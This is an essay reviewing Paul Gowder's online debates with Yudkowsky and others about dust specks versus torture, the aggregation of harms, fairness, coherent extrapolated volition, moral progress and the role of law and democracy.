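In *Who Told You Moral Questions Would be Easy?*, Gowder accused the other side of a bias toward closure, a wish for procedures that give an answer in every case, as adding up utility does. He wrote that Yudkowsky had begged the question by assuming that there is something in morality to maximise. Some moral conflicts may have no solution. Gowder's example, from Jean-Paul Sartre, was a young man in occupied France who must either care for his mother or join the Resistance. Many people feel that he will be to blame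 whichever he does. Gowder also objected to Yudkowsky's description of moral absolutes as comfortable, pointing out that it is not comfortable to hold that one may not torture a terrorist to find a nuclear bomb in New York.

Gowder's charge of bias is weak. People want answers to moral questions partly because they have to act, and the young man will end up either at home or in the Resistance. But Gowder was right that having to choose does not guarantee that one choice is better, and that using decision theory in morality needs an argument.

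The second post, *Knowing your argumentative limitations*, answered Yudkowsky's January 2008 essay *Circular Altruism*, and is very probably the draft that Gowder asked him to approve that month. It relies on a philosophers' saying, which *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains at length: if an argument leads from a premise to an unbelievable conclusion, one person will accept the conclusion and another will reject the premise. Let P be utilitarianism and Q the intuition that the specks are better than the torture. Gowder argued that Yudkowsky had shown, at most, that P and Q cannot both be true. This gives someone a reason to reject Q only if they have more reason to believe P than Q. But most utilitarians, he argued, came to P through their intuitions, either about particular cases or about the principle itself. They came to Q in the same way, so they have no more reason to believe one than the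 other.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion is slightly too strong for an audience of Bayesians. Suppose someone treats P and Q as independent and gives each a probability of 80%, then learns that they can't both be true. Ruling out that case lowers each probability to about 44%. The argument is therefore a reason to be less sure of Q, even though it gives no reason to prefer P.

The equal footing is also doubtful. Two beliefs can both come from intuition without being equally reliable, just as two witnesses can both rely on memory when only one had a clear view. Gowder considered the reply that many more cases support utilitarian intuitions. He answered that it was not obvious that the strength of intuitions can be added up in that way, and he was similarly wary of adding up harms.

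### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky conceded in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* that moral argument has nothing but intuitions to start from, and that even the rules of logic are intuitions in this sense. But he added that people also have intuitions about how to settle conflicts between intuitions, and that some first impressions survive reflection better than others. He called this project "renormalizing intuition".

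He then asked which of these seven claims Gowder meant by "utilitarianism":

1. Good consequences strictly determine which actions are right.
2. Whether an action deserves praise depends on whether the person was justified in expecting good consequences.
3. A 50% chance of something bad should count exactly half as much as the certainty of it.
4. Virtuous actions always maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, under some way of valuing them.
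5. Two harmful events are worse than one.
6. Two independent harms of the same kind, to different people, are exactly twice as bad as one.
7. If one harm is much worse than another, some tiny chance of the worse harm is preferable to the certainty of the lesser one.

Yudkowsky accepted claims 3, 5, 6 and 7 and rejected claim 4. He was unsure of the wording of claim 1, and thought claim 2 true but oddly self-centred. Gowder could accept that two harms are worse than one, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether they are exactly twice as bad.

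A commenter named Neel Krishnaswami doubted that "exactly twice as bad" means anything. A ranking of outcomes shows only which is worse, and many different sets of numbers fit the same ranking. Yudkowsky answered by using gambles to define the phrase. Suppose someone thinks one punch in the face is exactly as bad as a one-in-a-billion chance of a week's torture for one person. For someone with this view, two punches to two people are twice as bad as one punch if they are exactly as bad as a two-in-a-billion chance of that torture. This makes the claim clear but doesn't prove it. Someone who believes that the total harm of punches has a limit would equate the two punches with a slightly smaller chance.

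Yudkowsky's evidence against first impressions came from research on scope insensitivity, the tendency to ignore quantities. People would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In an Israeli experiment, people gave far more towards treatment for one sick child than for a group of eight, though the target sum was the same. He thought this showed that the brain fails to multiply, not that children are worth less in groups.

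Yudkowsky argued that anyone who wants to save as many lives as possible should multiply the value of a life by the number of lives saved. With $100, someone could give $20 to each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives apiece, or all of it to one that saves 50,000. A person who feels the same about 5,000 lives as about 50,000 may choose the five efforts and save only 25,000. He added that the value of saving a life should not depend on how many other people are alive elsewhere, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one.

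That is a good argument about lives, and it also counts against a limit on the total harm of specks. It is less effective against someone who puts specks and torture in different classes of harm, because that person can save as many lives as possible, and prefer fewer specks to more, while denying that any number of specks outweighs torture. The research on scope insensitivity gives some reason to distrust that denial, since nobody can picture 3^^^3 of anything, but it does not show that the denial is false.

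### Money pumps and the promised answer

Yudkowsky also warned that people who depart from utilitarianism end up with circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become a money pump. Starting with B, they pay a penny to swap it for A, another to swap A for C and a third to swap C for B. They then have B again and are three cents poorer.

Gowder objected that this is contrived and never happens in the real world. If preferences cause trouble only in highly unrealistic situations, he wrote, "Big deal." He had a point, since in practice most people would stop paying after a round or two. But the pump is meant to show that the preferences make no sense together, and it can do that even if it never happens. Gowder also relies on his own verdict about 3^^^3 specks, which is an unrealistic case too, so he can't easily dismiss other cases for being unrealistic.

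He could have given a better answer. Preferring the specks to the torture is circular only for people who also agree, at every step from torture down to specks, that a slightly milder harm to many more people is worse. Someone who rejects one of those steps, as believers in a limit or a strict ranking must, has consistent preferences and cannot be money-pumped this way.

Gowder also thought that some judgments are more certain than any argument against them. He said that people know slavery and genocide are evil better than they know the premises of any argument to the contrary. That seems right, but the judgment about dust specks is much less secure, as his own remarks about undeveloped intuitions suggest.

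After Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Gowder wrote in a comment about a meetup that he owed Yudkowsky a "surreply" on the specks but was very busy. None of the later comments from the same account contains the surreply or mentions a post that does. *Knowing your argumentative limitations* cannot be the surreply, because it came before Yudkowsky's essay, which was a reply to it.

### The debate in 2026

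In March 2026 Bentham's Bulldog revived the case for torture, relying mainly on the step-by-step argument. Boiling one person in 200-degree water is bad. Boiling 100 people at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and boiling 10,000 at 199.98 is worse still. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from step to step, then putting a huge number of people in mildly uncomfortable water is worse than boiling one person. Cooling the water by 100 degrees takes 10,000 steps and multiplies the number of victims by 10^20,000, which is still far less than 3^^^3.

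Most philosophers accept that "worse than" does carry over in this way, so opponents usually have to say that some step does not make things worse. Those who think harms add up only to a limit can say this without treating any particular temperature as special. They hold that the total harm rises at first, while there are few victims, and falls later, when the numbers are so large that multiplying them again adds almost nothing. But they must still accept that, late in the series, sparing each person an imperceptible amount of pain matters more than adding 99 new victims for every existing one.

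Bentham's Bulldog also gave a reason to trust principles over cases, which bears on Gowder's claim of equal footing. If intuitions are right 90% of the time and a principle applies to 100 cases, a true principle will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one counterexample is weak evidence against it. However, a false principle that fails in only a few cases would look much the same, so the weight of a counterexample depends largely on how strong the intuition about it is.

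Huemer's argument from risk is harder to answer. It starts with a choice between sparing everyone on Earth a painfully stubbed toe and taking a one-in-N chance of preventing a single torture, where N is unimaginably large. Sparing the toes seems better. The same choice could arise in each of N isolated galaxies. If sparing the toes is better in each galaxy, whatever happens in the others, it is better in all of them together. But taking the chance in every galaxy would prevent one torture on average. So some number of stubbed toes is worse than one torture.

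Gowder had partly accepted this in his first post, saying it is not irrational to blink away a speck instead of taking an action with a 1/3^^^3 chance of saving someone from torture. He could still reject the conclusion, because "not irrational" is weaker than "better", and choices that are acceptable one at a time can be wrong together. For example, polluters often say truthfully that their own contribution makes no difference, even though their combined pollution does harm.

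*Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a follow-up from the same month, quotes a related argument by Elliott Thornley. Suppose each of an enormous number of people must either get a certain speck or run a tiny risk of torture, and nobody knows who the victim would be. If the risk is small enough, everyone is better off running it. (The printed comment swaps the two options.) The argument is persuasive when people share the risk equally in advance, but less so when the victim is already known, because that person faces certain torture and has no reason to agree.

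Thornley's argument is one of a family that began with the economist John Harsanyi, who argued from a few conditions that welfare should be added up across people. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* states them informally. One is that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Another is that expected utility should govern judgments about what is better overall as well as what is better for each person. Gowder had accused Yudkowsky of assuming this second condition. Harsanyi's theorem relies on it to justify adding, so a critic of adding has good reason to challenge it, but must then say how else to compare risks.

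The other side's most detailed defence in 2026 drew on the nervous system. A commenter argued that a speck activates nerve fibres for light touch, whose signals the brain mostly filters out, whereas torture activates pain fibres and the circuits of agony. On this view, a trillion light-touch signals never add up to one pain signal, just as a trillion radio waves cannot knock loose an electron that a single gamma ray can. The argument explains why no speck victim is in agony, which was not in dispute, but it does not show that minor harms to many people cannot together matter more than agony in one. Another commenter imagined one person choosing between ten years of annoying pain and a 10^-100 chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Anyone who takes the chance is weighing one class of pain against the other.

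Ibrahim Dagher defends a limit on the total. He replied to Thornley that he still gave the additive view about a 40% probability, and that the argument from risk worried him most.

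## Fairness, politics and law

During the dispute over dust specks, Gowder had argued that some moral conflicts may have no solution. In July 2008 he and Yudkowsky discussed what that would mean for someone trying to build a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) that acts on human values. Gowder thought political philosophers had long been working on much the same problem. Yudkowsky doubted that their work would help anyone write the program.

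### Dividing a pie

The discussion took place under Yudkowsky's *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), a dialogue published on 3 July. Xannon, Yancy and Zaire find a blueberry pie in a forest. Yancy thinks it is fair for each of them to get a third. Zaire, who is hungry, claims half. Xannon wants consensus and suggests averaging their ideas of fairness.

Averaging the proposals lets a person get more by claiming more. If Xannon and Yancy both propose thirds and Zaire proposes to take half, Zaire gets 7/18 of the pie, or 39%. If Zaire proposes to take all of it, he gets 5/9, or 56%. A commenter called Peiter noticed this and pointed out that the other two could match whatever Zaire claimed, which would bring everyone back to a third.

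Gowder asked what the point of the dialogue was, and whether Yudkowsky realised that there was a huge literature on procedural fairness. A later commenter, AnthonyC, described one such procedure, in which someone makes one cut from the centre of the pie and then slowly swings the knife round. Anyone may call "cut" at any moment and take the slice. People who end up with too little can't complain, because they could have called sooner. But this wouldn't satisfy Zaire, because it satisfies only people who already accept equal shares.

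Yudkowsky was more interested in that further disagreement. He told Gowder he was writing for people who heard that an AI should be friendly and asked "Friendly to who?" People can disagree about how to divide the pie, then about what makes a division fair, then about how to settle that. He wanted to know where these disagreements stop. He feared that political philosophers wrote only with human beings in mind.

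Gowder answered that they did discuss this, in a different vocabulary, and cited the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. He got the title slightly wrong, but probably meant Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999). In the philosopher David Estlund's summary, Waldron argues that reasonable people disagree so widely about justice and rights that nobody has a morally acceptable basis for letting judges overrule majorities. Any theory of justice the judges used would be open to reasonable objection.

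The reference to Waldron was apt, but his thesis does not obviously end the regress, since people can also reasonably object to majority rule. Even if a vote settles what the law is, it can't settle whether votes should decide such things. Legislatures can at least repeal their mistakes, but a mistake may be impossible to reverse once a superintelligence is acting on it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

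Yudkowsky then asked how political philosophers would build a superintelligence to answer moral questions if someone first had to specify exactly what it should compute. Gowder called this a fascinating question and doubted it had a standard answer. He suggested either assuming that moral questions have answers a superintelligence could find, or having it work out what an ideal democracy would decide.

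Yudkowsky refused to assume the hard problem away, but he saw a primitive resemblance between the ideal democracy and his own proposal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he had tried to describe the objective of a friendly AI, which was roughly to do what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better.

Gowder had already read the proposal and thought it "basically correct", but he wanted a different justification for it. He wanted the machine to model and improve one morally relevant human ability, responsiveness to reasons, because that would help it approximate the right answer. He did not want it merely to model what people would choose, which he called "a Xannon thing".

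On Gowder's view, the considered judgment of humanity is evidence in the way a jury's verdict is. Twelve people who have heard the case are more likely than one passer-by to be right about whether the accused did it, but their agreement does not make the accused guilty. If everyone's improved self would still commit some fallacy, a machine that only models their choices should follow those choices, while Gowder's machine should try to correct the mistake.

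This requires some standard for what counts as a mistake, and Yudkowsky immediately asked for one. He said that for every possible mind that takes a fact as a reason to value something, there is another that takes it as a reason to value the opposite.

Gowder replied with a dilemma. If a sufficiently ideal process of reasoning would lead all the relevant minds to the same values, the superintelligence should copy that process. If it would not, he saw no basis for asking a superintelligence at all, and "we might as well flip a coin."

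The dilemma leaves out partial agreement. Ideal reasoners might all condemn torture and still disagree about how to divide a pie, so a superintelligence could act on their agreement about torture without deciding how to divide the pie. When people want different things, a compromise may suit all of them better than a coin toss.

Much also depends on which minds are relevant. Gowder admitted that he was hiding the hardest questions in that choice and in the definition of rationality, because an ideal process cannot choose its own starting rules without circular reasoning. He wrote that people at some point have to declare their axioms and go with them.

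He soon found a better answer to the point about possible minds, in a comment on Subhan, a moral sceptic in another of Yudkowsky's dialogues. Gowder noted that possible minds also do mathematics and logic differently, so if their disagreement discredits morality, it discredits everything else as well. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a truth must persuade every possible mind. But morality and mathematics may still differ, because strange values need not stop a mind from getting what it wants in the way that wrong arithmetic would if it were building a bridge.

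### Who orders the arguments?

Yudkowsky next raised the practical difficulty that people may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the arguments. Even ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. He suggested that a program might weight each possibility, perhaps by its length, and combine them.

Gowder thought this was another question about what counts as rational. In his view, either some order is justified or society has to choose. He concluded that politics comes before the workings of a superintelligence, since humans must "collectively muddle through" to produce something to feed into it. He added that Aristotle was right to call politics the ruling science.

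Yudkowsky replied that nobody could hand the problem to a superintelligence without first telling it how to decide what was rational. He asked Gowder whether a certain order would count as the rational one if 98% of humans, under 98% of the extrapolated possibilities, would choose it and claim that it was uniquely correct. If Gowder would not answer, Yudkowsky wanted to know what procedure would settle the question.

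For this reason, Gowder called the matter "irreducibly social". If no procedure gives a justified answer, he said, people can only use what their society accepts when they build the machine.

This is in tension with his reason for wanting a different justification. He had objected to treating human choices as the standard, but he now defined good reasoning by whatever a particular society accepted. He could reply that only the axioms are conventional, and that people who reason carefully from accepted axioms often overturn accepted beliefs. But he had also said that society would decide which minds count. If the Athenians of Aristotle's day had built a superintelligence on these terms, they might have excluded their slaves, and careful reasoning by everyone else might not have led to their inclusion.

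Gowder's answer isn't a specification either, because a programmer would still need to know which society to consult and whether 98% is enough. In 2008, the other 2% of humanity was more than 130 million people. However, Yudkowsky's questions are just as much a problem for his own proposal. Somebody has to choose to weight arguments by length, and others could reasonably object. Yudkowsky allowed "bootstrapping", in which a machine starts with a rough method and uses it to find a better one, but someone must still choose the rough method. Gowder was right that this choice is political, even if he could not say how to make it well.

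Another commenter, Lake, said that few things would settle a political problem faster than the backing of an all-powerful mind. Such backing wouldn't make the result fair, though.

### Natural slaves and moral progress

Aristotle came up again in a later discussion of whether morality can improve. A commenter called Nick argued that finding better means to the ends people already hold does not count as moral progress. Gowder asked why not, pointing out that Aristotle believed some people were naturally suited to slavery and that people now know this is false.

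Suppose a society always holds that beings with human intelligence and complex emotional lives deserve equal treatment. In year 500, it discovers that a group it has mistreated fits this description and begins to treat the group as equals. Gowder thought this was clearly moral progress, because the society now applied the same principle more accurately.

Nick's objection has some merit. Two doctors may care equally about their patients while only one knows that a drug is dangerous, and nobody would call the other doctor less moral for that reason alone. But slavery is a poor example of an innocent mistake. Slave owners profited from believing that their slaves were inferior, and giving up a belief that serves one's interests can be a moral achievement.

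After hearing more from Nick, Gowder conceded "fair enough" but offered a harder case, in which people think some fact about a person would permit enslaving that person, then learn that it is true of nobody. He thought this would still be progress "in some sense", and it would certainly free the slaves. But these people would be ready to enslave anyone they later found who fitted the description, so they would still have something to learn about morality.

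Gowder doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the two kinds of change. Many Christians once thought the Bible justified slavery but later changed their minds, and he asked whether this was a purely moral change or a better reading of religious thought. He also recommended Joshua Cohen's paper "The Arc of the Moral Universe" for a more sophisticated version of the idea that unjust societies are less stable and that this instability can lead to moral improvement. Stability alone would be an unreliable guide to justice, since slavery lasted for many centuries.

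### Neutrality

Gowder also defended people who decline to take sides. He wrote as Paul_Gowder2 that neutrality is often a judgment about how much the reasons for taking a side matter. His example was the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, where he thought both sides had committed so many atrocities that the extra blame for committing the first was a "rounding error". Someone who refuses to discuss who started it may therefore have thought about the question and found it unimportant.

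This is a good defence of neutrality about who started a conflict, though not about every other aspect of it. If two neighbours have slashed each other's tyres for ten years, it hardly matters who started it, but it does matter if one has offered to stop and the other has refused.

### Banned speeches and insured drivers

In another thread, Gowder defended people whose behavior psychologists had apparently shown to be irrational. According to the summary he was discussing, students at the University of North Carolina became more opposed to coed dorms after learning that a speech against them had been banned, even though they hadn't heard the speech. The suspected cause was the tendency to value something more because it is scarce. Gowder thought the students might be applying Bayes' rule, since administrators have more reason to ban a speech that would convince people.

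Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.3 that the speech would persuade them. Administrators would ban a persuasive speech with probability 0.2 and an unpersuasive one with probability 0.05. Then:

P(persuasive, given the ban) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.095 ≈ 0.63

The student now thinks the speech would probably have been convincing. To see why this should change their opinion of the dorms, suppose also that they would be 80% sure coed dorms are a bad idea after a persuasive speech, and 30% sure after an unpersuasive one. Before the ban, their confidence should be 45%, the average weighted by how likely each kind of speech is. After the ban, it should be about 62%.

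Gowder stated the main condition, which is that students must believe good reasons, and not mere eloquence, would convince them. The result also depends on why administrators ban speeches. If they ban persuasive and unpersuasive speeches equally often, a ban is no evidence about the arguments, and if they mostly ban crude abuse, it may even count against the speaker. An experimenter could test the explanation by telling some students that a burst pipe had forced the cancellation. If those students also turned against coed dorms, that would cast doubt on Gowder's explanation.

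He was less successful with a study of mock jurors. They awarded a victim $4,000 more on average when the driver said he had liability insurance than when he said he had none. When the judge then told them to ignore the insurance, the difference rose to $13,000. Gowder thought it reasonable to award more when an insurer would pay, because an insurer can spread the cost over many customers, though this was not the jurors' legal job. He also suggested that jurors might treat the judge's instruction as a sign that the driver was insured. But the driver had already told them he was, so the instruction could hardly have made them surer. Gowder accepted that the jurors had probably overreacted.

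### Law as theatre

Gowder's fullest comments on law date from December 2006, two weeks after his defence of bias. In "Law as No-Bias Theatre", Hanson had suggested that law exists mainly to make disputants shut up. He argued that legal processes are so hard to understand that losers do not know exactly what to complain about, and that long, expensive cases leave them too tired to complain. In *law is there to make disputants shut up…* (2006), the economist Arnold Kling saw merit in this and quoted another part of Hanson's argument, that people would need few legal rules if they trusted jurors to pursue justice or efficiency without much bias. Each side would tell its story, and the jury would decide as it thought best, like King Solomon.

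In comments on Overcoming Bias, Gowder argued that societies give jurors rules because jurors, however unbiased, have no right to impose their own rules on other people. He held that only elected representatives have that right. He thought that in a democracy, law should express the will of the people, within certain limits.

Gowder treated procedural law, such as the rules of evidence, separately. These rules may correct jurors' biases, but they also make results and costs more predictable. Some serve other purposes that legislators have chosen. Rape shield laws, for example, protect people who say they have been raped from having their sexual history made public.

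A commenter called Perry objected that much law does not come from legislatures. Judges made law long before there were democracies, and private merchant courts developed the practice of endorsing cheques. Kling passed on an everyday example from a podcast. People who leave a bag on a cafeteria seat expect the seat to be free when they return with their food, though no legislature has addressed this.

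Gowder knew that judges make law, but said that elected representatives can change both that law and constitutions. This is a reasonable answer about who is ultimately in charge, though amending a constitution can be very difficult. The same answer also weakens his case against Hanson's juries, because a legislature could let juries decide as they pleased by statute, and repeal the statute if the results were bad. The juries would then be as accountable as judges who make common law. Gowder's point about predictability is the better objection, because people cannot obey or plan around a rule that a jury will invent after they have acted. Perry also stressed stability. Hanson answered that jurors could take it into account, but Perry expected them to neglect it.

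Gowder then argued that a policy is better, other things being equal, if a democratic government adopts it, because this expresses the autonomy of its citizens. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that if the policy was the same, he did not care "whether the government is a giant green fire-breathing monkey." He valued democracy because he thought it produced better policies than other systems of government. Perry agreed that democracy was only a tool, but was not sure that it produced better policies, and asked whether a majority vote to kill all atheists would be legitimate.

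Gowder's limits on the popular will presumably rule out killing the atheists. His claim about autonomy is plausible too, since adults often resent having a choice made for them even when they would have chosen the same thing. But it is hard to see how a law expresses the autonomy of the people who voted against it. He would need to say that they share in the decision by having an equal vote, which would make equality at least as important as autonomy, as it later was in his first book.

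The claim would also have helped Gowder in 2008. If no process of reasoning can settle what a superintelligence should value, he needs a reason to prefer politics to tossing a coin. One reason is that people who vote or bargain have at least taken part in the decision. Yudkowsky, who cared only about the resulting policy, would probably not have accepted that reason.

Gowder did not think legal training made people rational. When a commenter called Steve brought up the skill of winning arguments, Gowder said that law school was probably the easiest way to acquire it, but that the skill was not the same as rationality. Yet he also defended the lawyer's habit of revealing tensions in an opponent's argument. Posting as Paul_Gowder2, he suggested to another commenter that this surely helps people discover the truth.
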